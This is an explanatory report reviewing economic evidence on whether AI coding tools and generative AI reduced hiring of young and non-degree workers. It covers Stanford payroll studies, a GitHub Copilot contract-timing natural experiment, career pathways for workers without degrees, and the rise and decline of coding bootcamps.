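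The pattern is clearer in occupations where at most 30% of workers have degrees. Young people's employment grew in the least exposed of these and fell in the most exposed, and the difference extends to workers up to age 30. The paper suggests that experience may protect workers less in these jobs than in graduate ones. There is a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds, very few of whom can have finished a bachelor's degree, though that sample is small and its figures fluctuate.

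These two results answer the objection that a general hiring slowdown could produce the gap. People in exposed occupations more often start work at 22 or later, after college, so a slowdown would shrink the youngest age group more in those occupations than in jobs people enter from high school. The gap also appears in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where starting ages differ less.

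They are weaker evidence about the degree-free route into programming. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of user support specialists have a bachelor's degree, the lowest share among the main computing jobs, so none of those jobs would fall under the 30% limit. The exposed jobs in the low-degree group are more likely to be receptionists, bank tellers and office clerks. An occupation's decline also doesn't show which workers lost jobs. If a firm hires fewer receptionists and gives the remaining jobs to graduates, the occupation shrinks slightly, but people without degrees lose many more jobs than the overall decline.

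Because the study groups workers by age, a 32-year-old who leaves a restaurant job, takes a course and looks for a first programming job would be grouped with developers who have a decade of experience. The study would probably miss a collapse in hiring of such people.

The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, records each person's education. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used it to compare young and older workers in exposed jobs and in other jobs. Young people's relative employment in exposed jobs had fallen about 12% by the period from mid-2025 to September 2026, and the estimate for college graduates alone was almost the same. The sample of graduates is small, however, so the true figure for them could be zero. Meng and Chen also cite work by Ozimek and Goldschlag, who found weaker employment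 among young adults with and without degrees.

### Did hiring fall before ChatGPT?

David Deming, a Harvard economist, told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet make the same argument in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), based on more than 238 million American job advertisements. They found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve had just begun its fastest series of interest rate rises in forty years.

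Their case also depends on how quickly companies could have adopted AI. Almost half of the payroll decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened its chat model to other companies' software only that March, and it did not sell a business version of ChatGPT until August. Few large firms could have reorganized their work around AI by June.

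Iscenko and Curto Millet explain the concentration among the young with arithmetic about aging. If an occupation employs equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and stops all hiring for a year without laying anyone off, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. An older group stays the same size because as many people age into it as age out. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can therefore look like a decision to stop employing young people.

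If AI had replaced juniors in particular, junior job postings should have fallen more than senior ones. In the two authors' data, both fell roughly in parallel, and junior postings leveled off sooner. Both authors work for Google, which sells AI and benefits from a reassuring answer, but anyone can check the dates.

The Stanford economists' reply on interest rates is only partly convincing. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, from 17.9 points to 17.8. But they concede that the sensitivity scores predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so the scores may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates peaked.

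They also examined the years before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, when office work continued from home and much other work stopped, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed compared with 2018 and 2019. Those most exposed occupations have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 were lost over roughly 28 months and returned them to their old level by November 2022, so the end of a pandemic boom cannot account for the 17 points lost in the following 43 months. But the decline was no steeper after ChatGPT than before it.

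Remote work may also explain the fall in junior hiring, because juniors learn less when their senior colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler, using online résumés and job advertisements, found that AI exposure no longer predicted the fall once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP records and found that AI exposure still mattered and remote work did not. The two analyses define a junior differently, one by role and the other by age, but the opposite results suggest that the choice of data matters a great deal.

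Some economists attribute young workers' difficulties mostly to a general shortage of openings. In a study reported by CIO Dive, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their workers but hire few new ones. They attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) also attributes young graduates' difficulties to a low hiring rate, and finds no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries.

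The Stanford estimates have become less certain. One version compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm. In the 2025 release, this comparison showed a decline of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed quintile. With corrected data and the same rules for choosing firms, that decline is about 5% and could be due to chance, though the decline in the second most exposed quintile is still about 12%. Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the decline AI caused.

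### Government records and earlier recessions

ADP's payroll panel has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants, to represent all employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the panel but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, which include much of the software industry, they nearly agree, at 23 points and 21. So the study's figures probably exaggerate the gap for the economy as a whole, but there's less reason to doubt them for the firms where many programmers work.

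In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) uses Census Bureau data that link employers to their employees. The data classify people by industry, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release and held steady in less exposed ones. Tucker finds that hires dropped suddenly at the time of the release, which supports AI as a cause, but also that some trends shifted at the start of the pandemic. He estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

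The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate with fewer young employees means fewer hires. If a firm with 100 young employees used to hire 20 a year and now has 80 and hires 16, its hiring rate is unchanged but it takes on a fifth fewer newcomers.

Meng and Chen used the same government records to track the industries that count as AI-exposed today through the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. The table converts their results into percentage changes in employment.

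| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10 | −23 | −13 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6 | −9 | +9 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7 | −7 | +2 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6 | −10 | +7 |
| Relative decline for the young in exposed industries | −15 | −18 | −16 |

The last row shows how much further young workers fell behind in exposed industries than older workers did. This gap is about the same size in all three periods, so a decline like the present one can happen without AI. Offices, banks and software companies seem to cut their youngest staff first in any bad period.

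Unlike in the earlier periods, overall employment was growing in the recent one. Exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier periods, but this time they kept about as many or added a few. Meng and Chen also looked at years without a recession and found that the recent relative decline was outside the usual range. The decline is less unusual when they compare exposed industries only with others in the same broad sector, so it may partly reflect trouble in a few sectors.

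The timeline is different in their household survey, where relative employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by only about 2% from November 2022 to June 2025. The 12% decline appears only after that, and it shrinks to about 2% in an alternative calculation that gives small occupations as much weight as large ones.

In SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal of Stanford note that an earlier Stanford analysis with added controls showed no notable decline in entry-level jobs until 2024. They consider a direct effect of AI more plausible by then because the tools had improved and their use had grown. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain most of the fall in 2022 and early 2023, while AI is more plausible as a cause of the later decline.

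### Employers that adopted AI

An exposure score indicates what AI could do in a job, whether or not anyone uses it there. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) instead looks for firms that were adopting generative AI. It uses résumé data on about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and counts a firm as an adopter once it advertised a job that involved building generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms were adopters by this measure, less than 4% of the firms but with about 16% of the jobs.

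From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then fell at the adopters, by about 9% relative to the other firms after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring, and juniors already at the adopters left less often than before. Adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also mentioned fewer tasks that AI can do.

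The fall began in early 2023, very soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, since it's cheaper not to recruit someone than to dismiss them later. They cannot test this directly. If they are right, firms that expected too much of AI may bring back some of the lost junior jobs.

The study compares firms that adopted AI with firms that chose not to, but adopters are much larger and their senior employment had grown faster since 2015. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for shocks to each industry and find no sign that junior employment at adopters responds differently to interest rates. They can't rule out that some firms had already decided to employ fewer juniors before they recruited someone to install AI. The total effect is also modest, since a 9% fall at firms with 16% of the jobs is roughly 1.4%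 of junior jobs, if juniors are spread evenly. This estimate excludes the many firms that use AI without ever advertising for someone to install it.

In their data, graduates of mid-ranked universities lost the most, and those from the most and least prestigious ones lost less. This doesn't fit employers simply taking the best-credentialed applicants and dropping the rest, because graduates of the least prestigious universities would then have lost the most. Employers may value those graduates for being cheaper, or the graduates may apply for different jobs. These findings cover only university graduates, so they can't show what happened to applicants who didn't go to university.

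The result in Denmark was the opposite. Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' use of AI to detailed official records and found effects on earnings and hours that Iscenko and Curto Millet describe as precise zeros. Young people's employment in exposed jobs also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that adopted AI did not account for the fall. The two studies may measure different things. A firm that recruits staff to build AI into its operations has gone further in adopting it than one whose employees use a chatbot, and an effect on hiring would appear first in the first kind of firm.

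Findings from other countries are mixed. SIEPR's review cites a British study with results similar to the American ones. Meng and Chen report that French employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs on permanent contracts but also ended fewer of those contracts, much like the American pattern. A Swedish study they cite suggests that laws favoring long-serving staff could make job cuts fall on young workers, whatever the reason for the cuts.

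### The rebound in software job advertisements

Demand for developers has recovered somewhat. SIEPR cites a July 2026 analysis by the job site Indeed, which found that advertisements for software developers had grown faster over the previous year than those for other occupations. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. Both findings are evidence against the idea that AI is eliminating programming as an occupation.

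Job advertisements are less useful for judging a beginner's chances. Their number can grow rapidly after a steep fall and still be well below its old level, and the figure combines senior and junior posts. Over the same year, the payroll gap for young workers in exposed jobs widened, which would make sense if most of the new demand was for experienced people. Advertisements have also become a less reliable guide to hiring because AI makes them so easy to write. The Stanford economists cite evidence that employers with AI help post more jobs but are less intent on filling them.

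### What the records can establish

Payroll, résumé and census records all show fewer young people entering jobs exposed to AI in the United States since 2022, mainly because of reduced hiring rather than dismissals. The records don't show how many would have entered without AI. To find that out, researchers would need to study firms that got AI tools for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

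The household survey records education, but it includes few young developers without degrees. Meng and Chen's sample from it has roughly 24,000 people a month. Developers without a bachelor's degree are fewer than one in 500 American workers, so the sample would contain fewer than 50 of them, and only a handful would be under 26. Hiring of new developers without degrees could halve without these records showing it.

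## A natural experiment on firms that adopted GitHub Copilot

Many large companies store their software on GitHub and review changes to it there. In January 2023, GitHub began selling these customers a business version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Some companies bought it months before others because their existing GitHub contracts happened to come up for review sooner. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used this difference in timing to separate the tool's effect from everything else that affected hiring after 2022.

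The sample is 5,414 firms that already used GitHub before Copilot went on sale. They average 8,284 employees and together employ about 38% of Americans in programming and related jobs. GitHub's records show when each firm bought its first Copilot license. The hiring figures cover January 2021 to June 2025 and come from Revelio Labs, which assembles job histories largely from LinkedIn profiles. The study's technical workers include software engineers, application developers, and people who work on data, testing, infrastructure, security and hardware design.

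### Why adopters and non-adopters are a poor comparison

By June 2025, 62% of the firms had bought Copilot. These firms were already growing faster before Copilot existed. Their workforce grew 10.5% between September 2021 and September 2022, compared with 5.4% at the firms that never bought it. They were also more than twice as large, and software engineers made up nearly twice the share of their staff.

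Comparing the two groups before and after ChatGPT's release gives contradictory results. Technical hiring fell about 10% further at the adopters, which would suggest that AI replaced workers, but their technical workforce grew about 7% more, which would suggest that AI created jobs. Both differences come from the adopters' heavy hiring in 2021. Their later hiring looks low by comparison, and their workforce looks large because they didn't lay those people off.

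In *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, LinkedIn researcher Mar Carpanelli discussed another such comparison with Amor. She and colleagues at LinkedIn and GitHub matched Copilot adopters to similar non-adopters among about 26,000 enterprises. The adopters were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and 6.6% more likely to hire an entry-level one. Carpanelli said that early adopters tend to be more technically mature and better resourced, and that this partly explains the increase.

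The two studies also measure different things. The LinkedIn and GitHub researchers looked at whether a firm hired anyone in a given month, and a firm that used to hire 50 engineers a quarter can cut back to 35 without any change in that measure. Raymond and Dillon also found no change in whether firms hired at all, but they did find a change in how many people firms hired.

### Contract dates set before the tool existed

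In a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to check the vendor, protect the company's code and agree on a price before developers can use a new coding tool. These people already work together about once a year to review the company's GitHub contract, so that is the easiest time to add Copilot. At any other time, a manager has to write a separate business case and wait for each department to approve it.

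Raymond and Dillon took each firm's first review after Copilot's launch, using the schedule as it stood in December 2022, and compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting. Nobody had chosen the dates with Copilot in mind. Firms with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, growth and mixes of staff, and differed noticeably only in size. They differed in size because GitHub's sales staff, whose commissions rose with contract value, had signed the biggest customers early in the year, and later reviews stayed near the same dates. Allowing for different trends by firm size or industry barely changed the results.

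The reviews increased Copilot adoption, an effect economists call the first stage. In the months before a review, about 4% of the firms without Copilot bought it each month. This rate didn't rise as the review approached, so firms weren't buying early in anticipation, but it jumped in the month of the review. Four quarters later, the share of firms with Copilot was 21.5 percentage points higher than it would have been without the review.

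### From the review date to the effect of Copilot

A review made no difference to adoption at most firms, because they either would have bought Copilot by then anyway or still didn't want it. About 21.5% of firms had Copilot only because their review had come up. The natural experiment measures the effect on these firms, called the induced firms.

Four quarters after a review, technical hiring was about 7% lower than at firms still waiting (0.073 log points, a logarithmic measure of proportional change). This is an average over all the firms that had reached a review. If Copilot was the only way a review could affect hiring, the whole fall must have happened at the induced firms, where it was 0.073 / 0.215 = 0.340 log points, or 29%. At a firm of average size, that means about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55.

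The size of the fall is uncertain. Dividing by 0.215 makes any error in the first number almost five times as large, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The evidence that hiring fell at all is stronger. In the monthly data, hiring was 7.6% lower twelve months after a review, a statistically significant result.

The estimates have also shrunk a little since Raymond and Dillon presented the work in July 2026. In the November paper, the monthly estimate for induced firms went from a 36% fall to a 34% fall, and the quarterly estimate for junior software engineers went from 45% to 40%.

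The calculation would be wrong if reviews affected hiring in some other way, as they might if companies set hiring budgets at the same time of year. To check this, Raymond and Dillon moved every review date back a year, to before Copilot was on sale, and found no clear effect on hiring. But this check covers only two quarters, and hiring was about 3% lower at the end of them, compared with 5% lower at the same point after the real reviews. Accountant hiring is a better check, because a general hiring freeze would have reduced it too. Firms hired as many accountants after a review as before.

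### Which jobs shrank

The fall was mainly in junior jobs that consist largely of writing code. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read LinkedIn descriptions of positions that began before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each job involved writing, testing, documenting or debugging code. The average share was 47% for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 7% for systems engineers.

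The table gives changes in quarterly hiring and departures four quarters after a review.

| | All reviewed firms (%) | Induced firms (%) | 95% interval, induced firms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical hires | −7 | −29 | −61 to +9 |
| Junior software engineers | −10 | −40 | −72 to +1 |
| Experienced software engineers | −3 | −15 | −56 to +64 |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5 | +24 | −22 to +122 |
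| Technical workers leaving | +3 | +17 | −28 to +89 |

Because the intervals are wide, hiring of experienced engineers could have fallen substantially without the study detecting it. The contrast between kinds of junior job is much clearer. Junior hiring fell in all four of the most coding-heavy roles. The estimates for the other four were all slightly positive, though none of those increases is reliable on its own. After a review, junior hiring was about 16% lower in the coding-heavy roles relative to the others, a gap far too large to be chance. A general freeze on technical hiring would not produce this pattern.

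Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the coding-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adoption reduces this to 52%. The remaining junior jobs in infrastructure and security may not be a good alternative for people without degrees. They hold about half of all network administrator jobs, but at these large firms, 26% of junior workers in the less coding-heavy roles have an academic master's degree, about the same as in software engineering.

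The firms cut back by hiring less, with no detectable increase in departures. Headcount didn't detectably change either, but a year is too short to see much. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires about 212 a year, so hiring 7.6% fewer for a year would shrink its technical workforce by only 2%. German manufacturers adjusted to robots similarly, keeping the workers they had and hiring fewer young people.

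Firms also advertised about 14% fewer technical jobs after a review, and the advertisements stayed up about as long as before. If firms had been looking for scarcer skills, the jobs would probably have taken longer to fill. There is also no sign that the jobs moved to India, but the estimate for India is too imprecise to rule that out.

Raymond and Dillon show how junior hiring can fall even if coding assistants help beginners most, using an equation for the labor that a firm needs from any group of workers:

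labor needed = (total software work × the group's share of it) / output per worker

Suppose cheaper software leads a firm to do 10% more software work. Senior developers use Copilot to do some of the routine coding, so the juniors' share of the work falls from 40% to 30%. Each junior also gets 26% more done, the average gain in the field trials. The firm then needs 1.10 × 0.75 / 1.26 = 0.65 times as much junior labor as before. This example is hypothetical, and the study can't measure the three quantities separately. But growth in the total amount of software work would affect junior and senior developers in the same firm alike, so the difference between the two groups must come from who does the work or how much faster each group gets.

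### The effect on people without degrees

After a review, the share of newly hired junior software engineers with a master's degree or doctorate did not change detectably, and neither did their average time since the bachelor's degree. Among newly hired experienced engineers, the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the average time since the bachelor's degree rose by about 1.3 years. These are averages over all reviewed firms, so the changes at the induced firms were presumably larger. Employers seem to have hired fewer juniors, whose credentials were similar to before, and about as many seniors, whose credentials were better.

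A firm that cuts junior hiring can take on far fewer people without degrees even if its mix of juniors stays the same. Suppose an induced firm used to hire 100 junior software engineers, 14 of them without a bachelor's degree, which matches the share among all American software developers. If it cuts junior hiring by 40% and keeps the same mix, it hires 60, about 8 of them without a degree. That is six fewer than before, although the firm cares no more about degrees than it did. It also hires 34 fewer graduates, who may then compete for the computing jobs that are more open to people without degrees.

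The study never measured the share of juniors without degrees, so that share may have fallen further. Raymond and Dillon counted master's degrees, doctorates and the years since a bachelor's degree, which can't be calculated for someone without one. The degree level is missing from 35–44% of the job records they used to describe these workers. Some of those people have no degree, and others didn't list one. If the firm in the example had become choosier and hired only 4 people without degrees among its 60 juniors, these measures could easily have failed to show it.

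The illustration may also overstate how many workers lack a bachelor's degree. About 90% of the technical workers at these firms have one or a higher degree, according to Raymond and Dillon's July slides, so a starting figure of 10 in every 100 without one would be closer than 14. The same 40% cut would then leave 6.

Advancing to a more experienced role may also have become harder. After a review, firms hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, with no detectable fall in the number of such jobs they filled internally. A self-taught developer who already works at one of these firms can probably still move up there, where managers know the person's work. The other usual way to advance has been to take a better job elsewhere, but outside applicants now face more competition from people with advanced degrees.

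### How much of the hiring slump this explains

Across the whole sample, technical hiring per firm fell from 55.3 a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. This drop is almost exactly the size of the estimated effect at induced firms, but that is a coincidence, since the drop covers all firms, including those without Copilot.

Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of this slump to Copilot, depending on which firms the estimates apply to. The 10% estimate includes only the average effect of reaching a review. Applying the larger effect found for induced firms to those firms alone gives 19%. The 51% estimate is based on the assumption that all adopters, including those keen enough to buy Copilot without waiting for a review, responded as the induced firms did, but nobody knows whether this is true.

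Even on the highest estimate, about half of the slump had other causes. Technical hiring began falling in March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot existed, and firms that never bought it also cut their hiring. This supports Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument that the slump began too early for AI to have started it. The results also suggest that AI later made the slump worse for junior developers, which the Stanford payroll data could not establish.

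These are effects on individual firms, and adding them up doesn't give the effect on the whole economy. Someone whom a large bank no longer hires may find a programming job at a smaller company, and the study wouldn't show it. On the other hand, firms that use AI well may take business from competitors, which then hire less. Across the economy, employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly than before. Crane and Soto (2026) found in *AI and Coder Employment* that slow growth in the industries employing coders doesn't explain the slowdown. Their figures don't separate junior from senior workers.

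The study also has no data on small firms, which may have been more open to people without degrees and may respond differently. A startup that can now afford to build more software might hire more developers. LinkedIn profiles are a reasonable record of professional staff at large companies, but probably a worse one of people who came from restaurant or warehouse work and never needed a profile. In a check of 100 automatic matches between GitHub's customers and their employers, 16 were to the wrong company, and such errors would tend to make the measured effect too small.

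Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. It isn't obvious which result the company would prefer, since a tool that reduces hiring appeals to some customers but also brings bad publicity. The more practical problem is that outside researchers can't repeat the study without the company's cooperation, because it depends on GitHub's private contract records.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

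The main estimates cover the first year after reviews that mostly took place in 2023, when Copilot was a code-completion and chat tool. Agents might replace more junior work than that tool did, and some senior work too. But hiring could recover if firms expected too much of Copilot in 2023, or if they later run short of experienced developers because they trained so few.

Early evidence on agents covers output more than jobs. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company introduced Claude Code and an agent version of Copilot in early 2026. Adopters completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used work records from 718 firms and found that agents made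 coding more productive, but total output and employment changed by less. Code review caused delays because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. That makes Ide's scale effect, in which seniors run more projects and need more juniors, less likely.

Chen and Stratton compared firms by when they adopted the tools, which the firms chose themselves. Contract reviews could again provide a cleaner comparison. They happen about once a year, and vendors use them to sell new products and larger usage budgets. Researchers could compare firms whose review came just after an agent went on sale with firms still waiting for theirs. Since many of the waiting firms would already have an assistant like Copilot, the comparison would measure the additional effect of agents.

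The comparison would be harder for agents than it was for Copilot, which had almost no competition in large companies until mid-2025. A firm waiting for its GitHub review can now buy an agent from several other vendors. If a review raised adoption by only 10 percentage points, a 29% fall at the firms that adopted because of it would appear as a fall of about 3% among all reviewed firms, which would have been too small to distinguish from chance in the current study.

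A new study could at least directly measure entry into technical jobs without a degree. The firms in the sample hired nearly 300,000 technical workers a quarter in 2022. If a tenth had no bachelor's degree, that would be about 30,000 people a quarter, while the government's household survey includes only a handful of young developers without degrees. LinkedIn profiles are too incomplete to identify workers without degrees reliably, so researchers would need employers' own records of applicants' education.

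## Job moves, bootcamps and interviews: evidence on workers without degrees

Researchers have studied workers without degrees directly, looking at the jobs they move between, the courses they take, and the hiring records of employers that promised to consider them. Little of this research is about programmers alone, and much of it predates coding agents. But it explains how people have reached better-paid work without a degree, and which of those steps AI could remove.

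### From low-wage work to better jobs

Opportunity@Work, an American non-profit, uses the name STARs ("skilled through alternative routes") for workers who have no four-year degree but have learned skills through work, military service, apprenticeships or community college. It counts more than 70 million of them. With the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, it has studied how AI might affect their chances of moving up. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) sorts occupations by their place in these workers' careers. Origin jobs, such as cashier or courier, pay little and are easy to enter. Gateway jobs, such as customer service representative, can be reached from low-wage work and build the skills for higher-wage work. Destination jobs, such as human resources assistant or sales representative, pay more.

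The classification is based on past job changes and the skills each occupation uses. In *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* (2026), prepared for a Senate subcommittee, Opportunity@Work's head of research describes an analysis of an estimated 130 million job changes between 2015 and 2024. The estimate is scaled up from the Current Population Survey, whose annual supplement asks people about their present job and their main job the year before. The analysts also compared occupations using a government database that rates how much each one relies on skills such as speaking or critical thinking. Gateway jobs are the occupations with strong links, in both moves and skills, to lower-paid and higher-paid work.

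Heck and colleagues then applied an exposure measure from Anthropic, which combines what AI models can do with how people use Claude. They classed the top quarter of occupations as highly exposed. About 15.6 million STARs work in these occupations, nearly 11 million of them in gateway jobs. STARs make up 62% of the roughly 60 million people in gateway jobs, so about three in ten STARs in gateway jobs are highly exposed. Of the pathways between gateway and destination jobs, 49% are highly exposed.

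That last figure sounds worse than the others partly because a pathway counts as exposed if the job at either end is. If three in ten gateway jobs and a third of destination jobs are highly exposed, and the two are unrelated, about 53% of pathways have an exposed job at one or both ends (1 − 0.70 × 0.67). Many "exposed" pathways may therefore start or finish in a job that AI hardly affects.

STARs are also less exposed than graduates. They make up 43% of workers in the most exposed quarter, while people without a bachelor's degree are 58% of all workers aged 25 and over. About 22% of highly exposed STARs (3.5 million of 15.6 million) have low "adaptive capacity", compared with about a third of all STARs. Adaptive capacity measures how well workers could cope with losing a job, based on savings, age, skills and the local economy.

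Six occupations account for almost 8 million of the 11 million exposed STARs in gateway jobs. Most of the exposed workers do clerical, administrative or customer service work, and few are programmers. Any resulting discontent might therefore be strongest in places that depend on office work, such as Jacksonville, Tampa and Albany, where the exposed share is highest, rather than in the centers of the software industry. Among computing jobs, user support looks most like a gateway, and about half of its workers lack a bachelor's degree. Heck and colleagues list computer support specialists among the jobs that AI might improve, by helping workers learn faster and fill gaps in their knowledge.

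They also emphasize that exposure doesn't mean displacement. The analysis applies AI exposure scores to job changes that had all happened by 2024. It shows which moves people used to make and how much AI could affect the jobs involved, but it doesn't show that fewer people are making those moves.

### Fewer gateway jobs, and jobs that teach less

Heck told the senators that AI could damage these pathways in two ways. The simpler one is that employers need fewer secretaries, bookkeepers and customer service staff, because much of their work follows rules. Five of the ten largest occupations with high AI exposure are gateway jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for all five to decline over the next decade.

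The other way leaves the job in place but removes what people learn from it. A customer service representative learns to calm angry customers by dealing with them. If an AI system takes the calls and the representative only supervises it, they may never develop the skills that used to qualify people for the next job. Heck thinks this may matter more than the loss of jobs, because nobody notices it happening. Workers find out years later, when they apply for a better job and are less qualified than earlier applicants were. He notes that a forty-year career contains about 80,000 hours of work, compared with about 13,000 hours of school by age 18, so even a modest fall in what people learn at work could outweigh a lot of extra schooling.

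The argument applies closely to junior developers, who learn by fixing small bugs and defending the fixes in code review. But it is an inference from how people learn, and Heck has no measurements of it. The best evidence for it comes from interviews and from trials such as Shen and Tamkin's.

Opportunity@Work also campaigns for employers to hire on skills instead of degrees, and it sometimes describes its research more dramatically in publicity than in the research itself. *Skilled Workers Are Finally Gaining Ground* (2026) describes the 11 million as gateway jobs "exposed to AI jobs losses", although the original analysis used a measure that covers good effects as well as bad ones.

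According to the same press release, STARs lost access to 7.4 million good jobs between 2000 and 2020 and have since regained 783,000, about a tenth. Employers' degree requirements probably caused much of the loss, but the number of graduates was also rising fast, and graduates would have taken a growing share of good jobs even if no employer had changed its rules. The organization says the recovery is concentrated among employers that redesigned their hiring, but employers that join a campaign for hiring without degrees may have been planning to do more of it anyway.

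This kind of analysis, which looks for jobs with similar skills, is less useful for programming than for office work because no common low-wage job teaches people to program. Shop workers who wanted to move to a software company usually had to learn programming elsewhere first, and during the 2010s many paid for a bootcamp.

### Who went to coding bootcamps

The first bootcamps opened in 2011, when employers wanted more software engineers than they could find. Course Report (2014), a website that reviews bootcamps, counted 2,178 graduates in 2013 and expected 5,987 the next year. The average course lasted ten weeks and cost $9,900. American universities were then producing about 48,000 computer science graduates a year. By 2023, almost 60,000 people a year were finishing a bootcamp, according to Drozdowski (2025), in *The Rise and Fall(?) of Coding Bootcamps*. Universities were offering bootcamps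 too by then, usually by lending their name to a course that a company such as 2U ran.

In an early test of bootcamps, the recruiting company Triplebyte compared about 100 bootcamp graduates with about 150 computer science graduates in its technical interviews. According to Fortune (2016), it concluded that bootcamp graduates had the skills for most junior programming jobs, because most companies needed people who could solve practical web development problems. Coding agents are now good at the same kind of problem.

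Most bootcamp students already had degrees. Eggleston (2021) surveyed 3,043 graduates of 101 schools for Course Report's *2020 Coding Bootcamp Alumni Outcomes & Demographics Report*. About 27% had no bachelor's degree, and more than half of that group had attended college without finishing. The average student was 31, older than the young workers in the payroll studies, and had about seven years of work experience. Only 11% had worked in IT, web development or design, while 13% came from hospitality, retail or tourism.

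The survey also shows how people with different amounts of education did afterwards.

| Education before the bootcamp | Average pay before ($) | Average pay after ($) | Employed after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 34,869 | 61,836 | 83 |
| Associate's degree | 41,591 | 57,762 | 82 |
| Bachelor's degree | 45,266 | 71,267 | 90 |

After a bootcamp, people without a college degree earned about $27,000 more a year and those with a bachelor's degree about $26,000 more. The bootcamp seems to have raised pay by about the same amount for both groups, so it didn't close the gap between them.

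### Why placement rates look too good

In Eggleston's survey, 79% of graduates had worked in a job that required the skills they had learned. The true share was probably lower, because the schools distributed the survey to their own graduates, people with good news are more likely to answer, and students who dropped out aren't included. Suppose 500 of a school's 1,000 graduates find such a job. If 20% of those 500 answer the survey and 5% of the others do, the school hears from 100 graduates who found such a job and 25 who didn't, and reports a placement rate of 80%.

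Regulators' findings suggest that errors of this size did occur. In 2017 the Flatiron School paid to settle a case in New York after inflating its placement rates and its graduates' salaries. In April 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took action against BloomTech, formerly Lambda School. The company had advertised that 71% to 86% of its students got jobs within six months, but it privately told investors the figure was closer to 50%, and some internal figures were as low as 30%. Its chief executive had also announced a 100% placement rate for one group of students, and later admitted privately that the group had only one student.

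BloomTech's students took a large risk on these numbers. Most agreed to pay 17% of their pre-tax income once they earned more than $50,000 in a related job, until they had made 24 payments or paid $30,000 in total. The company called these agreements risk-free, but the CFPB found that they were loans with an average finance charge of about $4,000.

Even so, bootcamps were probably an important way into software without a degree. If 27% of the 60,000 graduates in 2023 had no bachelor's degree, and between half and four-fifths of those found work that used their new skills, that would be about 8,000 to 13,000 people a year. That would be a significant inflow, since the United States has roughly 290,000 software developers without a bachelor's degree. However, some of these jobs would have been in testing or support, and 2023 was a bad year to look for work.

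### Did AI close the bootcamps?

Some bootcamps failed before AI could write useful code. Reuters' *Some Coding Boot Camps Stumble in a Crowded Field* (2017) reported that at least eight had closed or said they would close that year, including Dev Bootcamp and The Iron Yard, two of the best known. Schools that closed more recently gave different reasons. Southern New Hampshire University cited AI among its reasons for closing Kenzie Academy in 2023. Codeup, in Texas, blamed the economy later that year, and Launch Academy blamed a crowded market in 2024. In December 2024, 2U, which had trained more than 96,000 people with its university partners, replaced its bootcamps with shorter courses in specialized skills.

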